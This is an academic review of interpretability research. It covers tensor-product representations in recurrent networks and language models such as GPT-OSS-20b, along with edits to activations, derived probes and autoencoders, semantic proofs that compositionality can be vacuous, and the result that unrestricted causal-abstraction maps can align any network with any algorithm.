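A good fit doesn't show that the network makes every distinction the formula makes. If a network recorded only positions from the left, bidirectional roles would still fit it perfectly, because the formula could use the same vector for "second from the left, third from the end" as for "second from the left, last". McCoy and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether networks use TPRs at all rather than exactly which ones. To identify the network's own roles, one would have to remove distinctions from the formula until its accuracy dropped.

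### From recurrent networks to transformers

*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, before it was named, with networks that read a sequence of up to six digits and then reproduced it. For networks that read from left to right, bidirectional roles gave an accuracy of over 99%, left-to-right roles 87%, and right-to-left roles 11%. Networks that combined the digits along the branches of a tree needed roles that specified positions in the tree. Networks that read the sequence in both directions did not fit any of the six role schemes tried. They were also only 83% accurate at reproducing the sequence, so they may never have learned a reliable code for order.

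The same 2018 study found clear role-filler structure only in networks trained on artificial sequences, and much less structure in four networks trained on real sentences. A bag of words predicted the vectors of these four networks almost as well as any other scheme, and on most tasks classifiers gave similar results for bag-of-words approximations and the others. The researchers conjectured that these networks encoded a bag of words "plus some incomplete structural information".

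In these experiments the researchers chose the roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) had the method learn them instead. They applied it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. When they edited the network's vector according to the structure they had found, its output changed as they predicted.

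McCoy and colleagues (2026) first trained four kinds of network, including transformers, to copy, reverse, and interleave lists of letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and end of the list. An ordinary transformer has one vector per letter, so each vector may only need to encode its own letter. They therefore also built a transformer whose decoder receives just one vector, which must hold the entire list. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other.

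Extra parameters don't explain this success, since wickelroles did worse throughout despite providing 729 roles, each with its own vector, against 21 for the bidirectional scheme. McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, where the original order is irrelevant. The bag-of-words formula, which had failed on all the other tasks, worked at least reasonably well on this one. The method can therefore detect when a network makes little use of order.

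### The period at the end of a sentence

The activation at a sentence's final period can contain information about every word before it, even though language models don't normally compress a sentence into one vector. McCoy and colleagues studied this activation in seven models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B, at five layers each. They trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding text from the activation, then replaced the activation with the vector computed from the formula.

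The decoder reconstructed every test sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet" from the formula's vectors, using the roles subject, verb and object. For lists of three to five nouns, vectors built with bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real activations. A scheme that used the preceding noun as each noun's role did much worse, even though it had 301 roles and the bidirectional scheme had only 12.

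In short sentences with a fixed pattern, the subject is always the second word, so each grammatical role corresponds to a position. McCoy and colleagues separated the two with more varied sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". Bidirectional positions fitted much better than syntactic roles, which describe a word's place in the grammatical structure. This could have been because the decoder had to write out the words in order, so the researchers trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence, but positions still fitted better.

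The formula that best fits the representation at the period lists words with their positions in the sequence and does not treat "avoided the magician" as a unit. This counts against finding a linguist's constituents at the period, though other tokens may encode more syntax. The experiment also doesn't show whether the language models use this structure, because the decoder was a new network built to read it.

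### Six tasks in GPT-OSS-20b

McCoy and colleagues ran a language model with the formula's vectors in place of some of its activations. They used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence (as a passive, in the present tense, or as a yes/no question). They replaced the activations at every token and layer for the part of the prompt that varied, and left those for the fixed instructions unchanged.

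In the most accurate formula, each token's activation encodes that token and all the tokens before it. Each role combines the position of the encoded word with the position of the token whose activation encodes it. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the activation at "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as encoded at the object noun". "Spy" can therefore affect the activations at "helped" and "poet" differently.

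With this formula, GPT-OSS-20b's accuracy dropped by at most 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Its normal accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and above 96% on the other four tasks. Formulas in which each activation encoded only its own token did worse, so the activations must combine information about several tokens. Here, unlike at the periods, task-specific roles did better than positions in the sequence.

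This is a strong result because the formula replaced thousands of numbers at every token and layer. However, the researchers had to write a program to assign the roles in each task. In arithmetic, a digit's role also records whether the digit is negative and which operators have come before it. The formula therefore starts with an analysis of the expression, which GPT-OSS-20b has to work out for itself. McCoy and colleagues say they are describing the finished activations, not how the network produces them.

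The inputs were also unusually regular. The sentences came from grammars written for the experiment, every word was a single token, and no noun, verb or adjective occurred twice in a sentence. Choosing roles by hand would be much harder for ordinary text, where it is often unclear what the parts are.

### Moving "polite" from the object to the subject

Replacing a whole activation doesn't show that the network responds to its parts separately. To test whether it does, McCoy and colleagues used constituent surgery, a kind of edit that Soulos and colleagues had introduced. It subtracts one filler-role pair's contribution from the activation and adds another's.

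Take the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and suppose that a single vector encodes all of it. In a toy version with W and b left out, let

polite = (1, 0), subject-adjective = (1, 1) and object-adjective = (1, −1).

"Polite" in its original role contributes (1, −1; 0, 0) to the code, and in its new role it should contribute (1, 1; 0, 0). The edit is the difference between them:

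polite ⊗ (subject-adjective − object-adjective) = (0, 2; 0, 0).

Adding this matrix should turn the code into the code for "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The same matrix should work whatever the nouns and verb are.

In GPT-OSS-20b, the edit has to cover many activations. At "tourists", it subtracts "polite" as an object adjective and adds it as a subject adjective, using the vectors for that token and layer. The activation at "economists" also has to change, because it contains nothing about "polite" in the original sentence, where that word comes later. In the intended sentence, "polite" comes first and describes the economists. McCoy and colleagues changed every activation that should differ according to the formula. The model should then answer "The polite economists stop the tourists" when asked to put the sentence into the present tense. Edits that moved an adjective this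 way succeeded 98% of the time.

They ran 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, a hundred examples of each, with an average success rate of 90.3%. Some examples are:

| Edit | Success |
| --- | --- |
| replace a number in a sum | 97.8% |
| swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| change which function a program calls | 95% |
| move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |
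| move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |

Moving a relative clause can also require changing a verb in the model's answer. If "who helped the doctor" moves from a plural noun to a singular one, "help" has to become "helps".

McCoy and colleagues also tried changing only the activation at the edited word. This worked almost as well when they replaced one word with another, but much less well when they moved a word to a new role. So the model seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word, and information about how the words are arranged across many tokens.

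Grammatical roles explain what GPT-OSS-20b uses in these tasks better than word positions do. The model has no built-in position vectors that an edit could alter, because it uses position only when it compares queries with keys. It might still have learned a code for position, in which case the edits could merely be moving words along the sequence. But in a further experiment with passives and tenses, edits that respected grammar mostly worked, whereas edits that respected only word order mostly failed.

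### Withheld pairs

Even these edits don't rule out that the network has a separate vector for each filler-role pair, so that "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object" have no shared part for "cats". A fitted formula can hide this because W can undo the sharing that the formula appears to impose.

The short sentences about spies and poets used 96 different words and three roles, and each word and each role had a vector of 100 numbers. With that many dimensions, the word vectors can be linearly independent, and so can the role vectors. Their products are then also linearly independent, so W can map each product to any vector, and "spy" as a subject need have nothing in common with "spy" as an object. The perfect score therefore shows that the activation behaves like a sum with one term for each word in its position, but not whether those terms share parts. The edit to "polite" doesn't settle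 this either if the data used to fit the formula included "polite" in both roles.

McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld certain pairs when fitting the formula. In the letter experiments, for example, the fitting data never included C in third place. They did include C in other positions and other letters in third place, so if the network builds its codes from reusable parts, the fitted formula can predict the vector for the missing combination. The fitting data provide no information about that vector if the network has an unrelated vector for each pair.

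They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose a network copies A M C D Q W, and the withheld pairs are A in first place, C in third and D in fourth. Without reusable parts, it could at best place M, Q and W correctly and guess where the remaining letters, A, C and D, go. Three letters can fill three gaps in six ways, so the guess is right one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the chance is 1/n!, where n! is the number of ways to order n things. With one pair the chance is 100%, because only one letter and one gap remain, so the test is informative only with two or more.

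The formula clearly beat this baseline, at least when more pairs were withheld, in eleven of the twelve letter experiments, at the periods in all seven language models, and in five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS-20b. McCoy and colleagues also ran the test on artificial models whose codes they had designed. The formula handled withheld pairs well when the codes had reusable parts and failed when they didn't. This test provides the study's best evidence for constituents because it distinguishes reusable parts from a long list of memorised pairs.

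Arithmetic was the exception in GPT-OSS-20b. The model may represent a number differently when it is a factor than when it is an addend. Alternatively, withholding pairs may have left too little data to fit the formula, because arithmetic has few fillers, mainly the ten digits, and its roles depend on signs and operators. Replacing one number with another would work in either case, so the successful edits don't show which explanation is right.

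McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs from the formula but not from the networks' training. The test therefore concerns how a network encodes combinations it has learned. Networks with such codes may still do badly on new combinations.

### Approximately symbolic networks

On the more varied sentences, the decoder often reconstructed more sentences from the formula's vectors than from the real activations they approximate. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the real activations at the period, although it was trained only on real activations.

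McCoy and colleagues infer that the real activations are a noisy version of the formula's structure, and that the decoder learned to rely on this structure, so it makes fewer mistakes when given a clean version. They see this as support for Smolensky's limitivism, the view that networks match symbol systems only in a limit. Limitivism lies between eliminativism, the view that theories of the mind can do without symbols, and the view that a network can match a symbol system only by implementing one. They also cite the 90.3% success rate of their edits, which they think is too high for a model without symbols and too low for an exact symbol system.

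The 96% figure is good evidence that the decoder relies on the formula's structure, but weaker evidence that the rest of the activation is noise to the language model. The formula gives each word in each position one fixed contribution, so it leaves out anything that depends on a particular combination of words. What it leaves out interferes with the decoder's task of repeating the sentence. But GPT-OSS-20b has to predict what comes next, and for that it might matter a good deal that a spy helped the poet. McCoy and colleagues suggest that departures from strict symbolic structure may help networks combine rules with looser statistical knowledge.

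The comparison also favours the formula because the formula receives the correct words and positions as input. Even if a real activation encoded an adjective only weakly, the formula would add that adjective at its usual strength. So the 96% doesn't measure how much of the sentence one could recover from the real activation.

Some of the edits could have failed because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or estimated the vectors inaccurately. Even if one formula doesn't fit exactly, another might. McCoy and colleagues also don't specify which limit networks are supposed to approach. Possible limits include more training, larger networks and less noise. If the fit got steadily better across a series of networks, say of increasing size, that would be evidence for a limit. For now, "approximately symbolic" is a fair description of the results, but an exact symbol system with different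 roles could produce similar results.

### Analogies, probes, autoencoders and patching

Zhang and McCoy argue that the same formula explains why several common interpretability methods work. They fitted it to recurrent networks that copy or reverse six numbers, and to language models and embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector) that read sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." They then derived these methods from each fitted formula and compared them with the standard versions.

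Analogies are the simplest case. Researchers have long known that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is often close to the vector for "queen". In a TPR, changing the subject from "doctor" to "lawyer" adds W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject), whatever the verb and object are, so the difference from one pair of sentences can be applied to another. In ModernBERT, an embedding model, the differences from corresponding pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to each other (1 would mean the same direction), and their similarity to the formula's prediction was 0.94. Across the models, differences computed from the formula completed analogies at least as well as differences between real activations.

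A linear probe for the subject corresponds to unbinding. Zhang and McCoy undo W, unbind the subject role, and compare the result with the vector for each word. All three steps are linear, so they combine into one matrix of probe weights without further training. In EmbeddingGemma, another embedding model, this probe identified the subject 100% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a trained probe. In ModernBERT, it identified the subject 90% of the time, compared with 99% for a trained probe.

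Undoing W is difficult because, in the number experiments, it compresses 4,096 products into 256 numbers, which no matrix can reverse exactly for every input. Zhang and McCoy use an approximate inverse that limits the influence of very small components. They had to tune it carefully, and they say they have no principled explanation for why it works as well as it does. For one type of recurrent network trained to reverse sequences, the derived probe read the first number correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 59% for a trained probe. Yet when given the formula's vectors, the network's decoder reversed 99.96% of sequences correctly. An activation can therefore fit the formula even when a linear probe can't reliably read its parts.

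To derive a sparse autoencoder, they created one latent for each word in each role, such as "actor as subject". Its strength measures how much of that word they find when they unbind that role. They compared these with autoencoders that they had trained to have the same 159 latents. The table gives R², the percentage of the variation in the activations that each method accounts for:

| Model | Formula | Derived autoencoder | Trained autoencoder |
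| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT | 94.0 | 92.9 | 96.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 91.6 | 96.8 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 90.0 | 91.6 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.5 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 64.4 | 98.2 | 98.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.2 | 98.5 | 99.1 |

The first three are embedding models and the last three are language models. In the language models, the derived autoencoders do far better than the formula they come from. The formula receives only the three words and their roles, and assigns each word-role pair a fixed vector. The autoencoder takes the activation as input and can adjust the strength of each latent. Much of the variation that the formula misses therefore seems to lie along the formula's own directions, as if the models encoded the same pair more strongly in some sentences than in others.

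The last method is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Zhang and McCoy used prompts like "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". They copied in activations from a prompt about a linguist and measured how far the answer shifted towards "linguist". They then repeated this with activations computed by adding the formula's difference between the two subjects. Across all layers and tokens, the effects of the two procedures had a correlation above 0.999 in each of three language models.

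These results show that one formula can replace four methods, but they are weaker evidence for reusable parts. The word vectors had at least 128 dimensions for 82 words, and the role vectors had four dimensions for three roles, so W could again give each word-role pair its own vector. All four derivations would still hold if it did.

Zhang and McCoy's own experiments with withheld pairs bear more directly on reuse. In the embedding models, they withheld seven nouns from the subject role and seven others from the object role. The formula's average R² was 95% on sentences with withheld pairs and 97% on the rest, so it must have predicted most of what a noun contributes in a role from which that noun had been withheld. For the number sequences, the decoders were 94% accurate on average. This is less impressive than it looks because, if the sequences were otherwise random, about seven in eight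 contained only one withheld pair, and the baseline of McCoy and colleagues is 100% for those.

### Checks on the Othello probe

The factorised probe that Lee and colleagues trained on the Othello model uses separate vectors for squares and states. It decodes the board from an activation, whereas DISCOVER would build the activation from the board. Lee and colleagues ran several checks on whether the structure the probe finds comes from the model or from the probe itself.

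They point out that when the square vectors have 64 numbers, one for each square, the factorised probe is the ordinary set of 192 directions written in another way. They therefore focused on a smaller version with 52 numbers per square. To test whether any compression would work as well, they compressed the ordinary probes by keeping only their most important components. With the same number of parameters, the compressed probes were 85% accurate and the factorised probe was 99% accurate. The compressed probes needed about one and a half times as many parameters to reach 99%. Part of this gap may come from training, since the factorised probe was trained under its constraint, while the others were compressed after training.

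In another check, Lee and colleagues made artificial activations by giving every combination of square and state an unrelated random vector and adding up the vectors for each board. The factorised probe trained on these sums was again 99% accurate, even though the codes had no shared parts. High accuracy from a factorised probe is therefore not enough to show that a network's codes are factorised.

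The arrangement of the square vectors is more informative. In the probe trained on the Othello model, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board, far more than in the artificial case. The distances between squares in rows and columns accounted for 54% of the variation in similarity between their vectors, compared with 24% for the artificial activations. With the real model and random boards, the figure was 3%. Some information about the board's layout must therefore come from the model's activations on real games. Lee and colleagues still decline to claim that the model itself represents squares and states separately.

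## Why a mapping without restrictions proves nothing

Lee and colleagues' factorised probe was 99% accurate even on artificial activations with no shared parts, so a flexible method can fit structure that isn't there. Semanticists found an extreme form of this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when they proved that every language is compositional if you can freely choose its grammar or its meanings. A 2025 theorem gives a similar result for networks and the algorithms they supposedly implement.

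### Making any language compositional

Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that changing the syntax can make any assignment of meanings compositional. For a finite language, it is enough to treat every sentence as a single word, as people do with "kick the bucket", because then there are no complex expressions that could violate compositionality. Janssen's proof also covers infinite languages and needs only finitely many syntactic operations, provided that a computer program could list all the expressions.

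Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), kept the syntax and replaced the meanings. Let m(s) be the original meaning of an expression s, and let s.t be the expression that joins s to t. Zadrozny proved that there is always a new assignment μ for which

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

In the first equation, the new meaning of s is a function that gives the new meaning of the whole expression when applied to the new meaning of t. In the second, applying that function to the expression s itself returns the old meaning of s, so every old meaning can be recovered. Kracht (2009) notes that this result covers every language, including those that no program could list.

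One of Zadrozny's examples is "high seas", which means the open sea and has nothing to do with height. To turn it into a clear failure of compositionality, add the word "oceans" and suppose that it means exactly what "seas" means, while "high oceans" means oceans at a high altitude. The original meanings then fail the substitution test, since replacing "seas" with its synonym changes the meaning of the phrase. Zadrozny's construction gives the five expressions these new meanings, each of which is a list of arguments and values:

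| Expression | New meaning |
| --- | --- |
| seas | "seas" → sea |
| oceans | "oceans" → sea |
| high seas | "high seas" → open sea |
| high oceans | "high oceans" → sea at altitude |
| high | "high" → at altitude; μ(seas) → μ(high seas); μ(oceans) → μ(high oceans) |

To interpret "high seas", we look up μ(seas) in the list for "high" and find μ(high seas). Applying μ(high seas) to the expression "high seas" gives the correct meaning, the open sea. The lists for "seas" and "oceans" differ because each contains the word itself, so the list for "high" can pair them with different results without breaking the rule.

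In a language where a word can combine with itself, as in "very very", a new meaning may have to take itself as an argument. Ordinary functions can't do this, so Zadrozny used a version of set theory in which sets can contain themselves. He also showed that requiring meanings to be computable doesn't help, because μ is computable whenever the set of expressions and the original meanings are.

### Independent evidence for syntax and meaning

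Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, gives a much simpler construction with the same effect. Let the new meaning of an expression a be the pair ⟨a, m(a)⟩. No two expressions now have the same meaning, so the new meanings pass the substitution test trivially, and the old meaning is still there as the second half of the pair. This trick clearly reveals nothing about compositionality, and Westerståhl argues that the longer proofs reveal no more. The only reason to stop treating "seas" and "oceans" as synonyms is to save the principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who had learned only μ might not know what any of the expressions really means.

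He objects to Janssen's proof on similar grounds. Compositionality relates meaning to structure, but the structure in the proof need not be related to the grammar of the language. In a later handbook chapter, Janssen (1997) himself says that these proofs don't help semanticists, because they start from a complete assignment of meanings, and finding one is the hard part.

Lappin and Zadrozny reply in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* that Westerståhl fails to distinguish expressions that seem to mean the same from expressions that can be interchanged in any larger expression without changing its meaning. The construction can be made to preserve the second kind of synonymy, and no compositional assignment could give "seas" and "oceans" one meaning if they aren't interchangeable. Insisting that they share a meaning anyway adds a requirement that the bare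 principle doesn't contain. This is correct, but it supports Westerståhl's main point, because evidence can count against a semantic theory only if such a requirement is added.

Changing the meanings can also be legitimate. "A man is walking in the park" is true in the same situations as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park", but "He whistles" can follow only the first. If a sentence's meaning is just the conditions under which it is true, the two sentences are synonyms and compositionality fails. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof responded with a theory in which a sentence's meaning includes how it changes the context for later sentences. This also separates two supposed synonyms, but for a reason that applies to pronouns generally. Szabó (2008) holds that the principle of compositionality is empty only if one completely ignores the constraints on syntax and word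 meaning.

Restricting the functions that combine meanings also gives the principle content. Zadrozny's example is a grammar that builds numerals by adding a digit on the right. The value of the new numeral is 10 times the old value plus the digit, which is a simple polynomial. If the grammar adds digits on the left instead, putting 5 in front of 7 adds 50, but putting it in front of 23 adds 500. No single polynomial in the two values works for numerals of every length, so if the functions must be polynomials, the second grammar has no compositional semantics that gives numerals their usual values. But the restriction has to be tight, because a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any finite list of numerals. If the degree is limited to one, three suitable examples determine the function, and every further numeral is a test of it.

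Zadrozny's *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* proposes a more general restriction, which is to prefer the shortest description. Suppose ten verbs and a hundred nouns form a thousand phrases, all with ordinary meanings except "kick bucket", which means to die. Functions that list every case make this language compositional but take about 30,000 symbols to write. A grammar with a few general rules and a separate rule for the idiom takes fewer than 300. If compositional semantics means the simplest semantics that obeys the principle of compositionality, the idiom remains visible as an exception.

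### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

A researcher who claims that a network implements an algorithm has to say which part of its activations corresponds to which variable of the algorithm. The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise. Let τ be the translation from states of the network L to states of the algorithm H, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require that for every intervention i that ω covers,

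τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same state as making the matching intervention in the algorithm.

Their main example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have used to test abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or neither does. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables:

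v₁ = (x₁ equals x₂), v₂ = (x₃ equals x₄), answer = (v₁ equals v₂).

A test of whether a network has a counterpart of v₁ uses a base input and a source input. The base could be circle, circle, star, star, where both pairs match, so the answer is yes. The source could be circle, square, star, star, for which v₁ is false. An interchange intervention gives v₁ in the base run the value it has in the source run. In the algorithm, v₁ becomes false while v₂ stays true, so the answer changes to no. In the network, the researcher copies the part of the activation that supposedly encodes v₁ from the source run into the base run and lets the later layers finish. If the network also outputs no, it passes this test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such tests, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

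This is activation patching applied to part of an activation. The difficulty is finding the right part, which is rarely a set of neurons. Atticus Geiger and other researchers developed distributed alignment search, which searches for this part by training an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. Given activations h_b for the base and h_s for the source, the method computes φ(h_b) and φ(h_s), replaces some coordinates of φ(h_b) with those of φ(h_s), and applies φ⁻¹ to get an activation. Training adjusts φ, but not the network, so that the network gives the algorithm's answer after as many swaps as possible.

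In the original method φ is a rotation, and the swap reduces to

h′ = h_b + P(h_s − h_b),

where P is a matrix that keeps only the component in one fixed subspace. With such a map, researchers matched a network trained on hierarchical equality to the algorithm above. They had failed to do so with sets of neurons. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation, or even linear.

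### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, one can match any network to any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
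3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

They argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice models seem able to produce all their outputs.

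A toy version shows how the proof works. Suppose the base above is input 3, the source is input 7, and an activation has two coordinates. Let φ turn the activation for input n into (n, n), so that each coordinate identifies the whole input, and let the first coordinate stand for v₁. Swapping that coordinate from the source into the base gives (7, 3). No input produces (7, 3), so the inverse of φ can send it to any unused activation. Since (7, 3) identifies both the base and the source, we can work out that the algorithm would answer no after this swap and choose an activation that makes the later layers answer no. The same procedure works for every other pair of inputs, and there are always enough unused activations to keep φ invertible.

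The fifth assumption covers swaps that change nothing. If the base and the source are both input 3, the result is (3, 3), an activation that occurs naturally, so the network's own answer has to be right.

We can match the same network to a different algorithm by changing the choices. One such algorithm has a copy of x₁ as its only intermediate variable. Since x₁ is a circle in both inputs, this algorithm still answers yes after the swap. The map then only has to send (7, 3) to an activation that leads to yes. Everything specific to either algorithm is in the map. The network only records which input it received and can produce each answer.

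The construction needs unlimited precision, because a coordinate stored in 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536 inputs. It also amounts to a lookup table for every possible swap. The theorem therefore leaves open whether anyone could learn such a map from data.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map: the identity (which works directly with neurons), a rotation, and a non-linear, reversible neural network. They first used small three-layer networks that were over 99% accurate on hierarchical equality. With rotations, accuracy on the swaps fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that v₁ and v₂ are harder to find there. With the non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of map.

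They then applied the most complex map to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. In the best of five runs, interchange intervention accuracy was over 80%. As training went on, simpler maps reached high accuracy too.

The second task was indirect object identification. After a text like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models available at many stages of training, and had 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. With the non-linear map, accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. It was lower for the two smallest models after full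 training, perhaps because late training made the necessary information harder to reach.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores later in training. A rotation scored close to perfectly only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

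These results go beyond the theorem, since an untrained network violates the fifth assumption. They probably occur because nearly every test involves a real swap, after which the map can steer the network to the right answer, as it does in the proof. All three kinds of map failed for one algorithm, scoring about 50% when the intermediate variable in the equality task was a copy of x₁. Further experiments suggested that the network's activations contained the information and that the non-linear map was too small to use it. Geiger and colleagues say that Sutter and colleagues found such maps strikingly difficult to learn, but this seems true only for that algorithm.

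In the trained equality networks, the non-linear map also matched a version of the algorithm that has v₁ but not v₂ and computes the rest in one step. These two algorithms don't conflict, because the second only describes the computation in less detail. But according to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several competing algorithms can align with one network, and that a single algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. A high score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is unique, or even that the variable is in only one place.

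### How far the analogy with semantics goes

Zadrozny's new meaning for a word records the word itself and what happens in each combination. In the proof about networks, each coordinate records the whole input, and the inverse map lists the right outcome for each swap. Both constructions work because any list of cases defines a function, provided each case has only one value.

Geiger and colleagues mention the resemblance to the semantic results in a footnote, but mainly compare the theorem with an older dispute about computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation requires only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost anything implements almost any computation. Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The new theorem is a stronger challenge than Putnam and Searle's argument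 because its mappings also match the effects of interventions.

The analogy with semantics is imperfect. Zadrozny's theorem holds for any original meanings, however absurd. The theorem about networks applies only if the network retains information about its input, can produce every output, and gives the same answers as the algorithm. Swapped activations also have to pass through the network's later layers, which the map can't change.

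Semantics and neural network research also have different evidence available. Speakers can judge whether "seas" and "oceans" are synonyms, and their judgements count against a semantics that separates the two for no good reason. Nobody has comparable judgements about activations, but researchers can train an alignment map on some inputs and test it on others. Zadrozny's μ can't be tested this way because it is already defined for every expression.

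### Is it implementation or explanation?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion about implementation. They illustrate the issue with a circuit for hierarchical equality in which one unit computes the answer from all four inputs in one step. Another unit computes whether the first pair match, but nothing uses its value, and no unit computes whether the second pair match. One can still relabel the circuit's states so that it implements the two-step algorithm, by treating v₂ (whether the second pair match) as true whenever the two units agree.

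The drawback is that the interventions become strange. To make v₁ false, one has to both set the first unit to a value and rewire the answer unit so that it indicates whether the second pair differ.

On this view, the circuit implements the algorithm if one allows such operations, but the algorithm may be a poor explanation of what the circuit does. A complicated map can give full control over the circuit on a fixed set of inputs, but people usually want to know what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the two-step algorithm, she should also be able to solve the task with arrows. If she fails, her internal state represented sameness in a limited domain at best.

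On its own, the claim that a network implements a given algorithm is very weak. It is informative only if the researcher also says which maps were allowed and how well the match held on inputs that were not used to fit the map.

### Testing the map on new names

Test examples that a map has not seen can still be too similar to its training data to test whether it generalizes. The perfect scores on untrained language models were for unseen examples, but these contained the same names as the training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable.

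Such a failure doesn't show that the network lacks the variable, because a flexible map could overfit even if a simpler one would have found a genuine part. Success is more informative. McCoy and colleagues' test works on the same principle, since their formula had to predict the vectors for pairs withheld from the data used to fit it.

Generalisation can also concern the network's behaviour. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would perform on variants of a task. For instance, a model that can determine whether a price lies between two others might be given prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Models tended to succeed when they had correctly fitted the new input into the algorithm they already used.

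### Linear maps and the cost of complexity

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, in line with the linear representation hypothesis. The proof then fails, because a rotation can't send each swapped activation to an arbitrary point. The restriction also makes sense because attention and the MLPs both start by multiplying activations by matrices, so later layers can easily use information in a linear subspace.

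Linear maps can still fit too much. Choosing a 100-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional activation requires setting 66,800 numbers. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with a rotation was higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the rotation had learned part of the task. McCoy and colleagues' formula has a similar weakness, because its linear map W can give every filler-role pair its own vector.

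A linear map can also miss a variable that the network uses. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store a sequence using vectors whose direction encodes the symbol and whose length encodes its position, so no linear subspace contains the position separately from the symbol. Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who use only linear maps would be unlikely to find one.

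Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps build in an assumption about how networks encode information, while unrestricted maps make the result trivial. One compromise is to allow any map but penalize its complexity, as Zadrozny does with grammars. Researchers faced the same choice with probes and tried several measures, including the length of the shortest description of the labels given the activations, but none became standard. A rotation with 90% accuracy and an eight-layer map with 100% are hard to compare without deciding how much added complexity ten more points of accuracy justify. Description length puts accuracy and complexity on one scale, but one still has to choose how to encode the map, and that choice can matter when the differences are small.

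### Untrained networks as controls

Controls avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers fit the same kind of map to the real task and to a control task that the network is not expected to encode, and only the amount by which accuracy on the real task exceeds accuracy on the control counts as evidence. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks for probes in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. Training a probe on random labels is one such control, and Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied the idea to causal abstraction in 2024.

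An untrained copy of the network is another control. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly both before and after training, so its score is no evidence that the model learned the algorithm. The rotation's score rose along with the model's ability, which is much better evidence. Sutter and colleagues felt that this favoured the linear representation hypothesis but could not formalise the intuition.

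The comparison is limited because training could make a variable easier for a map to find without making the network use it as the algorithm describes. A score that rises with training also doesn't show which of two algorithms is right when both fit. Testing that requires swaps for which the algorithms predict different answers, such as the swap between inputs 3 and 7, where one predicts no and the other yes. Both algorithms should have maps of the same kind and size, fitted to the same data, and these swaps should involve inputs that weren't used to fit either map.

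## Conditions under which the parts can be recovered

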